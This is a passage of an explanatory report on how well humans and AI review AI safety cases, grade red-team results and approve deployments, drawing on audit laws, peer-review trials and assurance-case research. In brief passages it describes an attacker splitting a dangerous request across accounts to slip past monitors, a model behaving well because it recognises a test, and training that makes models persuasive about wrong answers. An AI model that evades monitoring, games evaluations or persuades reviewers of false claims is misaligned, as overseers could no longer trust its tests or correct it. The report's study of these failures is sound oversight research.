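| Illinois's SB 315 | The auditor must have "demonstrated competence". | Neither side can have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the results. |

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, auditors must register before conducting audits in California of the internal controls and processes that a company needs to comply with state law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must list any certifications they hold, follow recognised standards where suitable ones exist, and state in each report what they could not examine.

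One clause comes close to requiring evidence of accuracy. Auditors must describe the basis for any claims they make about the "accuracy, reliability, or validity" of their methods. An auditor who had tested its staff with planted faults could cite the results as that basis. But an auditor who makes no such claims has nothing to explain, and the law lets auditors redact trade secrets. The law also treats licensed accountants as meeting the independence and competence standards if they follow their own profession's rules. Those rules require professional competence, but an accountant who excels at checking financial controls may never have examined an AI model.

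SB 813 leaves more room for testing whether reviewers' assessments are right. It requires a state agency to write criteria by January 2028 for *independent verification organisations*, which it defines as auditors with "demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks posed by an AI system or model". Applicants must submit their qualifications, the methods and metrics they propose to use, and documents that let the agency check these claims. The agency must also plan for suspending an organisation whose conduct casts doubt on its competence. The text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) doesn't require anyone to measure how often an applicant's assessments are right, though it doesn't prevent the agency from asking for this. The scheme is voluntary, so no developer has to hire one of these organisations.

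Illinois goes further by requiring large developers of the most advanced models to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of such models, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and experience of employing or contracting suitable experts, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a ban on payment that depends on the result, which removes an obvious reason to pass a company that should fail. As the law firms describe them, the rules require expertise, experience and independence, but not measured accuracy.

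The Illinois auditor also has a narrower job than a safety-case reviewer. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and whether its internal controls support compliance. An auditor could correctly find that a company carried out every risk assessment it had promised, even though one of them contained a serious error.

The international standard ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, covers bodies that certify companies' AI management systems. It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard that expects certification bodies to evaluate their auditors and suggests methods such as interviews, observation and examinations. An examination could test whether auditors find planted faults, or only whether they know the standard. Certification is about how a company manages AI in general, so even a very accurate auditor would not be approving a particular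 model.

Lawmakers have good reasons to start with expertise and independence. Both are easier to check than accuracy, an accurate reviewer who is paid to approve can still do harm, and there is no agreed test of AI auditors yet for a law to require. But Burgman and colleagues' participants also had relevant training and experience, and their standing was a poor guide to who gave the best answers. When California's agency writes its criteria for SB 813, it could start by requiring each applicant to review the same set of extracts, some with planted faults and some without. The agency would then publish the hit and false alarm rates.

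## Do training and feedback improve reviewers?

Short courses have helped journal reviewers find more errors and helped forecasters give better probabilities, but the gains were modest. Practice helps most when people quickly learn whether they were right, and people who approve AI deployments seldom do. Companies could give red-team graders this feedback fairly cheaply, but could give approvers only part of it.

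### When does experience lead to good judgement?

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came to this question from opposite sides. Kahneman had studied professionals who were confident and wrong, while Klein had studied firefighters and nurses who sensed danger before they could explain why. When they compared their views in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they were surprised to find that they mostly agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions:

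1. The environment is regular, so there are stable links between what the expert can notice and what happens next.
2. The expert has had the chance to learn those links, through long practice with quick and unambiguous feedback.

Nurses in newborn intensive care units can meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, because the early signs are real and the nurses had seen many sick babies. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because a stock's price already reflects any public information that could predict it.

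The people who judge AI systems meet the conditions to different degrees.

| | Regular environment? | Enough practice? | Quick, clear feedback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | Mostly. Whether a recipe works doesn't depend on which model wrote it, though attackers change their methods. | Yes, often hundreds of transcripts | Only if a specialist checks the grades |
| Safety-case reviewer | Partly. Some kinds of fault recur, but models and formats keep changing. | Little, because one review can take months | Rarely, because nobody has a full list of the faults |
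| Approver | Weakly. Each model may have new abilities and safeguards. | Little. Members who lead OpenAI's advisory group do so for a year. | Almost never. Serious failures are rare, and nobody uses a refused system. |

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often had hunches that patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked these hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he infected the patients and made his hunches come true.

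An approver can be misled in a similar way without harming anyone. Suppose two systems have four faults each. The approver distrusts one system and orders extra tests, which find three of its faults. The other gets only the routine tests, which find one fault. The approver's suspicion looks justified, although the systems were equally faulty. After a few years of this, the approver may feel like an expert. Kahneman and Klein warn that people without real skill can't tell that they lack it.

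Both conditions concern intuition, though, and much of a reviewer's work doesn't depend on it. An engineer who tries to load a web page to test whether a computer is cut off from the internet can trust the result on their first day in the job. The conditions are a reason to doubt an approver's feeling that a safety case looks sound, but not to doubt a check that somebody else can repeat.

### Teaching reviewers to find errors

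The best evidence on fault-finding comes from a randomised trial with 609 BMJ reviewers, which Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) describe in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*. Each reviewer was to assess three papers, one before the training and two after. The researchers had planted nine major errors in each paper.

One group attended a full-day workshop on what editors want and how to appraise a clinical trial. Another group received similar material to study at home, and a control group got no training. Participants received the second paper two to three months after the training, and the third about six months later.

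| Major errors found, out of nine | No training | Home study | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper | 2.13 (24%) | 3.14 (35%) | 2.96 (33%) |
| Third paper | 2.71 (30%) | 3.37 (37%) | 3.18 (35%) |

On the second paper, trained reviewers found about one more error out of nine than untrained reviewers did. On the third, the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for reviewers' first scores and for multiple comparisons. They concluded that the benefit was no longer apparent. However, the gap shrank because the untrained reviewers' average rose by more than the trained reviewers' did. The untrained reviewers may have improved with practice, or the third paper's errors may have been easier to find, so some of the benefit could have lasted. Even in the best result in the table, reviewers missed more than 60% of the errors.

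Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. For the second paper, 92% of the home-study group did so, compared with 76% of the control group, and the gap was about as large for the third paper. All the papers deserved rejection, so a course that simply taught people to reject everything would have produced the same result. Without some sound papers, the study can't show whether training also increased false alarms. The number of planted errors that reviewers found is better evidence, because they had to identify a specific error to get credit for it.

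Trainees' opinions of the course were a poor guide to its value. About four-fifths of each trained group expected their reviews to improve. When editors rated the reviews from 1 to 5 without being told who had trained, the home-study group scored 0.29 higher than the control group and the workshop group 0.16 higher. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference below 0.4 would not matter to an editor.

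Other attempts have done no better on editors' ratings. In *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, Houry, Green and Callaham (2012) describe a four-year trial in which another medical journal gave half of its new reviewers an experienced mentor for their first three reviews. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials of training, mentoring and feedback, including the BMJ's, and found no overall improvement in review quality. However, the trials' results were inconsistent, and the combined estimate was imprecise.

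The feedback in those trials was the editor's rating of the review. A reviewer who gets 3 out of 5 learns that the editor was lukewarm, but not which errors they missed. An organiser who plants errors can give each reviewer a full list of the ones they missed.

A day of training is short compared with a review that takes months, so even a small and temporary gain could be worth having. An AI company could repeat the course shortly before each major review. But it would have less to teach than the BMJ did, because medicine has well-established rules for running a clinical trial and AI companies have no agreed format for a safety case. Some errors are also harder to catch than others. When Schroter and colleagues analysed the BMJ results by type of error in 2008, they found that reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a textbook mistake. They warned editors that errors about a study's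 context were especially easy to miss.

Graders have a simpler task, and brief training may help them more. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes a randomised trial in which Sattler and colleagues trained grant reviewers to use a scoring scale. The reviewers' scores agreed more closely after a short session, although the reviewers scored summaries instead of full proposals. Red-team graders could use a similar session to settle what counts as a success before they start grading.

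### Teaching people to give better probabilities

The Good Judgment Project, which found the superforecasters, also tested whether training improves ordinary forecasters. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the results of the first two years. In the first year, the project randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to different kinds of training and teamwork. The most effective course took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence and confirmation bias.

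Among first-year volunteers who worked alone, those without training had an average Brier score of 0.44 in the first week of a question, and those who took this course scored 0.40. The project used a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, so always answering 50% on a yes-or-no question would earn 0.50. Over the tournament's four years, trained forecasters scored 6% to 12% better than untrained ones.

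Mellers and colleagues found that training improved both calibration and discrimination, but the evidence was much stronger for discrimination. All groups were still overconfident, even though the volunteers were well informed. Events they called certain early in a question's forecasting period happened only about 70% of the time.

The benefit lasted through tournament seasons of eight to ten months, much longer than the clear benefit in the BMJ trial. But forecasters could reread the material whenever they liked, and the project revised it each year, so the result doesn't show that the benefit of one session lasts for years.

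The trial also doesn't show how much feedback helps by itself. Everyone could see their own Brier score, whether or not they had taken the course, so the trial measured what training adds to feedback. Scores alone may do little, since volunteers who returned for another year were not significantly more accurate than newcomers. Forecasters waited about three months on average for a question to close, and they couldn't learn from a Brier score which step in their reasoning went wrong.

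Faster feedback has worked better in the laboratory. In 1980 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions each, with a detailed report on their calibration after every session. People improved considerably, almost entirely after the first report. However, the improvement carried over only modestly to some related tasks and not at all to others.

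An approver who forecasts 30 test results a year would need almost seven years to get as much feedback as those volunteers had after one session. A company could speed this up by having the approver forecast the results of 200 archived red-team tests they haven't seen, then showing them the actual results the same afternoon. Because calibration transfers so poorly, old red-team tests would be better practice than general-knowledge questions.

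### Weakening confirmation bias

Training against a bias often works in a classroom, where everyone knows the lesson is about bias. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) found medium to large effects from a single session in two experiments that followed people over time. It is less clear that people remember the lesson at work, when nobody mentions bias.

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested the effect of training on 290 graduate students. Each student had one training session and, as part of their ordinary studies, solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. They had to decide whether a team should enter a car race despite a history of engine failures. Nobody told them the case was connected to the training. Some students happened to have the training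 before the case and others after it, so the researchers could compare the two groups.

Students who had already been trained were 19% less likely to choose to race, the worse option. (Another copy of the paper's abstract gives 29%.) If 70 in 100 untrained students chose to race, a 19% reduction would mean about 57 in 100 trained students did, so most would still have made the wrong choice. According to APS's *Debiasing Your Decisions*, the effect was as strong in students trained at least 43 days earlier as in those trained 11 days earlier.

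This is closer to a safety approval than most psychology experiments, but it has two weaknesses. The class timetable decided who trained first, so the groups may have differed in other ways. There was also only one case, and caution was the correct choice, so training that made students more cautious about everything would also have reduced the number who raced. APS reports that trained students wrote fewer arguments in favour of racing. This is consistent with less bias, but students who decided against racing for any reason would write fewer arguments for it.

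A longer course may do more. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a college class greatly reduced some biases for at least 16 months. A company might reasonably hire people who have taken such a course, though it would still need to test whether they find more faults.

### Three different gains

Each of the main trials measured something different. In this table, a dash means that the researchers didn't measure that outcome separately.

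| | Faults found | False alarms on sound work | Calibration | Confirmation bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMJ reviewers | Improved, at least for some months | – | – | – |
| Good Judgment Project | – | – | Improved slightly | – |
| Graduate students | – | – | – | Probably improved |

A course that provides one of these benefits may not provide the others. A reviewer could learn to state 60% confidence instead of 95% and still miss every fault in the document. A less biased reviewer might look harder for evidence of danger but not know enough chemistry to recognise it.

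Training or feedback can improve one aspect of judgement while making another worse. In 2000 Eric Stone and Ryan Opel compared two kinds of feedback. Telling people how well calibrated they were improved their calibration but not their discrimination. Teaching them about the subject improved their discrimination but made them more overconfident. A company that sends its reviewers on a chemistry course should therefore check their calibration afterwards.

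To measure the combined gains, a company could train a randomly chosen half of its reviewers, then give all of them the same test of finding faults planted in short extracts from safety cases, and repeat it with new extracts six months later. The BMJ researchers planned for 190 reviewers in each group, far more than an AI company is likely to have, so each person would have to review many extracts.

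### How airports plant threats

Airport screeners look for guns and bombs that they almost never see, and people are bad at finding rare things. In 2005 the vision scientist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Many airports therefore use software called *threat image projection*, which occasionally adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags the bag, a message explains that the weapon was fictional. If the screener lets the bag through, a message reveals the mistake. The software gives screeners more practice, immediate feedback and a reason to stay alert, and it gives managers each screener's hit rate.

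Laboratory results suggest how this could help. In further experiments published in 2007, Wolfe's team found that rare targets mainly change people's threshold for reporting a target, and hardly affect how well they can distinguish one from clutter. Most of the team's attempts to correct the threshold failed, but short bursts of practice with common targets and complete feedback worked. Afterwards, people kept a better threshold even when targets were rare again and they got no feedback.

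Planting should therefore help a lenient reviewer, like Ana in the earlier example, more than one like Ben, who could barely tell faulty cases from sound ones.

It is hard to prove that planted images help screeners catch real weapons, because real bombs are so rare. Undercover tests with physical objects are more realistic, and screeners have sometimes done very badly in them. In 2015 ABC News reported that investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons past US airport security in 67 of 70 attempts, although American screeners had worked with planted images for years. Some of those failures happened in body searches, where planted images can't help.

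### Planting faults for AI graders and reviewers

This method suits red-team grading well because graders read many short transcripts. Companies that hire people to label data already use something like it, mixing in "gold" items with known answers to check the labellers' work.

For the imaginary chatbot, the company could mix 20 harmful transcripts into the 400 real ones, after two chemists have agreed that the answers would help an attacker. A grader who catches 14 of the 20 has a hit rate of 70%, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 88%. If the grader kept the same hit rate over five batches, the interval would narrow to about 60% to 79%. The company should also plant some harmless answers that look alarming, to measure false alarms.

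The attack success rate must exclude the plants. If the grader counted 6 real successes and 14 planted ones, including the plants would raise the rate from 1.5% to 4.8%.

Graders should know that some transcripts are planted but not which ones. They may still learn to recognise the planted transcripts, for example because a chemist's writing doesn't sound like the chatbot's, or because the same transcripts keep coming back. Their hit rate would then rise without any improvement in their grading. The company can check for this by asking people outside the team to guess which transcripts are planted. If these outsiders guess better than chance, the company needs planted transcripts that are less recognisable. Real transcripts that earlier graders misjudged would be a good source.

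Immediate feedback makes this problem worse because every message shows the grader another plant. One solution is to reveal some plants right away for training and keep the rest secret until the end of the month for measurement.

Planting faults in a real safety case is harder. A reviewer may see only a few cases a year, so each planted fault yields little data, and two experts may need days to write a convincing fault and confirm that it breaks the argument. The fault is also hard to keep secret. If the organiser alters a log and the reviewer asks an engineer about it, an engineer who doesn't know about the test will say that the log is wrong. In the BMJ trial, some reviewers looked up the papers and found the published originals. Some of them realised that somebody had corrupted the text and searched harder, while others assumed that a published paper must be good.

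A planted fault could cause a reviewer to miss a real one. Schroter and colleagues suspected that some reviewers stopped looking once they had found enough errors to justify rejecting a paper. A safety reviewer who finds a serious planted fault might also stop looking, so the organiser should reveal that the fault was planted as soon as the reviewer reports it and ask them to continue.

To keep planted faults from affecting the approval, the company could give a sealed list of them to someone with no part in the decision. That person would open the list after the reviewers had submitted their findings and before the approver read them. A safer option is to plant faults only in old safety cases. Reviewers would then know they were being tested, but no planted fault could affect a decision.

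### What feedback could approvers get soon?

Approvers need feedback before disasters happen. Three kinds of information could provide it, but each would give a distorted picture of their judgement.

| Feedback | When it arrives | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Results of tests that the approver forecast | Within weeks | It covers only harms that the company thought to test. |
| Faults found by a second review team | Within weeks or months | Both teams tend to find the easy faults. |
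| Incidents after release | After months or years, if ever | It covers only approved systems and harm that somebody noticed. |

Forecasts of test results come closest to Kahneman and Klein's conditions, because the results come quickly and are fairly clear. But approvers may also control the tests. An approver who has forecast that fewer than 2% of attacks will succeed has a reason to end the red-teaming early, so someone else should set the number of attempts before the approver makes a forecast. A model that behaves well because it recognises the test would also make an overly trusting approver look accurate.

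A second team can show the first what it missed, but it will usually make the first team look better than it is, because both teams tend to find the same obvious faults. If a safety case has five obvious faults, each of which any team has an 80% chance of finding, and five subtle ones, each of which any team has a 10% chance of finding, the first team will find 45% of the faults on average. The second team will find 4.5 faults on average, of which the first team will already have found 3.25, so the first team would be told that it had caught 72%. A second team with different expertise, or with access to documents the first team never saw, would reduce this distortion.

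Incidents are the most vivid feedback, but they can reveal only wrongful approvals, not wrongful refusals. An approver who learns only from incidents will become stricter after each one and more lenient between them, without getting better at telling dangerous systems from safe ones. Near misses, such as an attack that got past the filter before a monitor caught it, happen more often than incidents, so a company could learn more by recording them too.

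Good feedback on easy questions can also make people overconfident about hard ones. Kahneman and Klein give the example of finance professionals, who get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements and may then trust their long-term ones, for which feedback is late and ambiguous. An approver with a good record of forecasting red-team results could make the same mistake about the chance of a catastrophe. This is another reason to keep a separate record for each kind of judgement, with the entry for catastrophes left blank.

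## Do structured review, panels and AI assistance help?

Good procedure can make up for some individual error. Several people who review a safety case separately should find more faults than one person, and writing down specific doubts may expose gaps that an ordinary reading would miss. These gains shrink when reviewers share blind spots, hear each other's opinions before forming their own, or depend on the same AI model.

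### What a panel can add

Suppose a safety case has one serious fault, and each reviewer has a 30% chance of finding it. If six reviewers work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.7⁶ ≈ 12%, so at least one finds it about 88% of the time.

Most real panels would do worse, because some faults are hard for everyone. Suppose each reviewer has a 55% chance of finding an easy fault and a 5% chance of finding a hard one, and half the faults are hard. Each reviewer still finds 30% on average, but six together find only 63%. Reviewers who had the same training or read the same documents will tend to find the same faults hard. A seventh reviewer like the others would raise the total to 65%, while one with different expertise who found half the hard faults and none of the easy ones would raise it to 81%.

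The panel also needs a rule for combining its findings. In this table, each reviewer again has an independent 30% chance of finding the fault in a faulty case, and a 10% chance of raising a mistaken objection to a sound case.

| Rule for refusing a case | Faulty cases refused for the right reason | Sound cases refused |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides alone | 30% | 10% |
| Any one of six objects | 88% | 47% |
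| At least two of six object | 58% | 11% |
| At least four of six object | 7% | 0.1% |

A majority vote catches almost no problems, because a reviewer's correct finding has no effect unless three other people made it too. A panel that requires two objections catches nearly twice as many problems as a single reviewer, with about the same rate of false alarms. A panel can do better still by checking objections instead of counting them. If one reviewer notices that an engineer loosened the chatbot's filter after the tests, the others can confirm this in the log.

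Some judgements are numbers, such as the chance that an attacker will get past the monitors, and a panel can average them. If n judges make errors of similar size, and r is the correlation between any two judges' errors, the average keeps this share of one judge's error variance (a measure of how widely the errors scatter):

remaining share = (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

Averaging the estimates of six judges with unrelated errors leaves 17% of a single judge's error variance. If the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.5, averaging leaves 58%, which is worse than the 50% left by two judges with unrelated errors. Even a thousand judges with r = 0.5 would leave about 50%. Averaging also can't remove a bias that every judge shares. For example, if all six judges assume that attackers use only one account, averaging their estimates won't correct the resulting error.

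### Why reviewers should write before they talk

Discussion can make people's errors more alike. If it raised the correlation between judges' errors (r) from 0.2 to 0.5 and changed nothing else, the error variance of the six judges' average would be 58% of a single judge's instead of 33%.

The best evidence comes from research funding and journals. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) collects 52 published experiments run inside working peer review systems. In one of them, by Jacqueline Lane and colleagues, reviewers scored grant proposals at Harvard Medical School and then saw a range of scores that the researchers had invented but attributed to other reviewers. Reviewers who saw lower scores cut their own by 0.75 points on average, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.43, on scales of eight or nine points. In a small control group that saw only their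 own scores again, nobody changed their scores.

Lane and colleagues concluded that people give more weight to criticism than to praise. Boudreau points out that reviewers who started near the top of the scale had little room to raise their scores. Among those who started in the middle, the downward and upward shifts were nearly equal, at −0.62 and +0.56. The experiment is therefore better evidence that reviewers move towards the group's scores than that they become harsher.

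These reviewers changed their scores even though they had already recorded a first one. A company should therefore keep each reviewer's first judgement and show it to the approver, even if the reviewer later changes it. Otherwise six reviewers who began with very different estimates could give the approver six similar ones, and the approver would mistake conformity for independent agreement.

Panel discussion may not make scores more reliable either. In a 2012 Finnish experiment, Mikael Fogelholm and colleagues randomly divided 30 reviewers, matched by expertise, between two panels that assessed the same 65 grant proposals. Two members of each panel scored each proposal separately on a six-point scale, then the whole panel discussed it and agreed on a score.

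| Scores compared | Proposals with a gap of two or more points |
|---|---|
| Two reviewers on the same panel | 40% on one panel, 36% on the other |
| The two panels' agreed scores, after discussion | 26% |
| The two panels' average scores, before discussion | 14% |

The averages look much better, partly because averages bunch towards the middle of a scale, which makes large gaps rarer. Kappa was 0.23 for both methods, so discussion probably didn't improve agreement, despite its cost. The experiment couldn't show whether discussion made the scores more accurate, because nobody knew the proposals' true quality.

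A safety panel still has a good reason to meet, because its reviewers can show each other a missing test or a false citation. The grant reviewers were agreeing on a score, which they could not check against a known answer. Safety reviewers should each write down their findings first, then use the meeting to check them.

### What procedure has changed in peer review

Boudreau finds that changes to procedure often alter reviewers' behaviour but seldom their conclusions. At one economics journal, a shorter deadline cut the median review time from 48 days to 36, and adding a $100 reward cut it to 27. Neither measurably changed the reviewers' recommendations. Structured checklists have sometimes made authors report more of what they should, but two trials of simple reminders to reviewers found no such improvement.

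The choice of reviewer made more difference. In an experiment that Boudreau and colleagues published in 2016, reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own research. Small random differences in closeness moved scores by almost a point. A company could therefore get a kinder review of its safety case by choosing reviewers from a neighbouring field, without pressuring anyone.

Boudreau also argues that peer review is better at filtering out bad work than at ranking good work. When William Baxt and colleagues sent reviewers a paper full of planted errors, the reviewers reported fewer than half of the errors, but 15 of 203 recommended acceptance. Reviewers in Fiona Godlee's trial reported about two of eight errors, and many recommended rejection.

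This is less reassuring for AI safety than for science. Neither test included a sound paper, so the false alarm rate is unknown. More importantly, a journal that rejects a flawed paper for the wrong reason has still kept it out, but an AI company that receives a critical review will usually fix the faults the reviewer named and submit the case again. If the reviewer named only two of eight faults, the other six may remain.

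### Listing doubts one by one

A company can help reviewers find more of those faults by making them work through the claims one at a time. For each claim, they write down the reasons to doubt it, called defeaters, and look for evidence that answers each one. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes a strict version called Assurance 2.0, in which a claim with an unresolved defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, including the conclusion.

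The most detailed test of listing doubts concerns the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory. The collider's particle beams are powerful enough to damage it, so a protection system has to extract them within 400 microseconds of a failure. In *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, Viger, Joyce and colleagues describe how three engineers and a doctoral student used public documents to build the argument that this system works. The four spent 91.9 working days, including time to understand the system, and listed 105 doubts.

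One claim was that the beam disposal equipment could safely absorb a beam. The team doubted this because the beam might be abnormally dense, which that equipment can't prevent. They found the answer in another part of the protection system, which monitors the beam. All six links they found between parts of the argument came from doubts like this one. An AI safety case has similar links, because a weak filter may be acceptable only if the monitoring works.

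CERN's experts then checked the list and confirmed all 102 doubts that the team considered relevant. They also identified six more that the team had dismissed, treated as claims or overlooked, so the team had found 102 of 108, or 94%. Ten of its confirmed doubts were not explained in detail in the public documents.

The team's real hit rate was probably lower than 94%. CERN's experts started from the team's list, so a doubt neither group thought of didn't count as a miss. The ten doubts may also have been familiar inside CERN, since its staff could explain several safeguards the team hadn't found in the documents. The collider was a mature, well-documented system, and Viger and colleagues expect worse results for newer ones. No second team reviewed the same system without listing doubts, so the study can't show how much the method added to the skill of experienced engineers.

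### Arguing that the system is unsafe

A list of doubts can leave out the same dangers the author did. A *counter-case* follows Nancy Leveson's advice to try to prove the system unsafe instead. For the imaginary chatbot, it might go like this:

1. An attacker can divide a dangerous request into 30 questions that each look like homework.
2. The attacker can spread them over ten accounts, so that the monitors see only three from each.
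3. The attacker can combine the answers without further help.

If the evidence supports all three steps, the chatbot is dangerous even though only 1.5% of the company's test attacks worked.

Barrett and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour. The developer argues that the system is safe, while challengers inside and outside the company try to defeat the argument. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a trial, in which the biases of prosecution and defence largely cancel out. But biases don't cancel if one side has much better evidence. A developer can run any test it likes on its own model, but an outside challenger sees only what the developer agrees to share.

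The evidence for counter-cases is mostly success stories. Barrett and colleagues cite an outside review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch. A participant partly credited the reviewers' mindset, because they weren't trying to confirm that the system was safe. The team that reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case also set out to prove the system unsafe, and found faults in most of it. Neither account has a comparison group, so we can't tell how many of those faults an ordinary review would have found, or how often people who set out to prove a system unsafe convince themselves of dangers that aren't real.

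An approver should therefore not treat a counter-case as a balanced estimate of the risk, and should give the developer a chance to answer it. A failed counter-case can also be useful if its writers explain what they tried and how much access they had.

### Putting numbers on the claims

A third method asks reviewers how confident they are in each claim, then calculates how confident they should be in the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues applied two formulas from Assurance 2.0 to part of a safety case about cyberattacks. That part argues that a company could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. The conclusion needs every supporting claim to be true. If the claims are independent, the reviewer can multiply their probabilities:

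confidence = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The second formula, the "sum of doubts", adds up the chances that each claim is false. It gives a minimum and doesn't need the claims to be independent:

confidence ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)]

The researchers illustrated this with made-up probabilities. They gave 60% to the claim that monitoring detects every new attack within a day, 90% to the claim that staff then update the safety case within five days, and 80% to the claim that the company takes the model offline within one more day. Multiplying these gives 43%. With four supporting assumptions included, the product fell to about 20%, and adding up the doubts instead gave a minimum probability of zero.

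To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a reviewer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven parts. If only 97% confidence were justified in each part, only 81% would be justified in the conclusion, and few reviewers could tell 97% from 99.3%. A complete safety case has many more than seven parts.

The formulas can also produce lower confidence for a more careful argument. If an author splits one claim into two smaller ones and the reviewer gives each 95%, confidence falls from 95% to about 90%, even though the split only makes the reasoning easier to check. Assurance 2.0 lets reviewers correct for this by hand, but the number then depends on the judgement that the calculation was meant to constrain.

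Other formulas for quantifying confidence have also given implausible answers. In a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 techniques. The techniques' inventors had usually supported them with an example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway reproduced such examples for ten techniques, then looked for inputs that would give an implausible answer, where possible by changing the original example. They found such inputs for nine. Only two of the 12 techniques had undergone any empirical assessment.

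Some of the techniques average reviewers' confidence in each claim, which can be misleading. Suppose reviewers of the imaginary chatbot are 95% sure that few attacks work and 95% sure that monitoring stops persistent attackers, but have 0% confidence that customers will get the system the company tested, because they know it will be a different one. The average is 63%, even though the argument fails without the third claim.

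A technique that fails on one counterexample might still beat unaided judgement on average. Graydon and Holloway argue that its supporters would need controlled experiments or historical studies to show this, and that they hadn't provided any. Until they do, an approver shouldn't use a high number from a formula to justify releasing a critical system.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, the main advocates of Assurance 2.0, accept part of this criticism. According to Barrett and colleagues, they want reviewers to establish that the argument is logically sound and settle its defeaters before calculating anything. Reviewers would then never reach the 63% above, because the false claim would stop the process first. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend using the calculations mainly for less critical systems and treating absolute figures with caution.

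This answers the objection about unsound arguments but not the one about validation, because sound logic doesn't make the reviewers' probabilities accurate. The numbers are more useful for deciding what to work on. With the example figures of 60%, 90% and 80%, improving the first claim to 90% would raise the product from 43% to 65%, while improving the second to 99% would raise it only to 48%. The company should therefore start with the monitoring, and this advice would still hold if all three figures were moderately wrong.

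### AI systems as reviewers

Boudreau expects AI to help most with filtering, because people can write down what a basic fault looks like. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking four language models to review four published safety and security cases, for systems such as a drug pump and a self-driving car. The study varied the instructions and repeated each test five times, producing 960 reviews.

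When the models had step-by-step instructions, their reviews were mostly specific and informative. DeepSeek-R1, for example, noticed that the drug pump's case gave no evidence for its claim that the pump prevented overdoses. Every AI reviewer in Litvak's test on psychology papers missed this kind of omission. Yu and colleagues gave the models an outline in which each claim should lead to its evidence, which may have made the gap easier to see than in ordinary prose.

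The models also invented parts of the cases and missed simple errors such as duplicate labels. Their ratings of a case's quality agreed about as often as expected by chance (Fleiss's kappa between −0.16 and 0.15). Yu and colleagues had no list of the cases' real faults, so they couldn't measure what share the models found, and one person rated all the reviews. The researchers concluded that human reviewers are still necessary. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better, but a company would have to plant faults in a case to measure how much better.

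Barrett and colleagues replaced a panel of human experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small model. They gave the copies roles such as economist or policy analyst and used the *Delphi method*, in which panel members answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the AI panel was better calibrated than the site's users.

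The panel's good calibration may partly reflect caution, though, because its probabilities were less extreme than the human forecasters'. Good calibration also doesn't show that the panel could tell which events would happen.

The 50 copies are also far from 50 independent experts. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, the average of their answers would still have about 90% of the error variance of a single copy. The researchers gave more weight to copies whose answers changed least between rounds, but a copy can be consistently wrong.

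They then asked the panel how likely eight doubts about the cyberattack safety case were to prove justified. The panel rated seven of them between 62% and 73% likely, and gave similar answers each time they repeated the process. The method is therefore reproducible, but its accuracy couldn't be checked because nobody knew the right answers. Barrett and colleagues suggest combining human experts with models, which would at least add people whose errors differ from the model's.

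### Persuasion and deference

An AI assistant can make a reviewer's judgement worse if the reviewer trusts it when it is wrong. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but when it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% for the least experienced and about 46% for the most experienced.

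Models can also learn to make wrong answers convincing. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback, which rewards answers that people like, made models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and 18.3% on programming problems. They had only a few minutes for each answer, far less than a safety reviewer would have.

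In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues reported that more recent models beat champion debaters at changing people's minds and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. This gives a company reason to worry if the same model helps write a safety case and then answers reviewers' questions about it. The result doesn't show that AI could talk an expert into accepting a faulty case, because it concerns opinions and donations, not technical claims that a reviewer can check.

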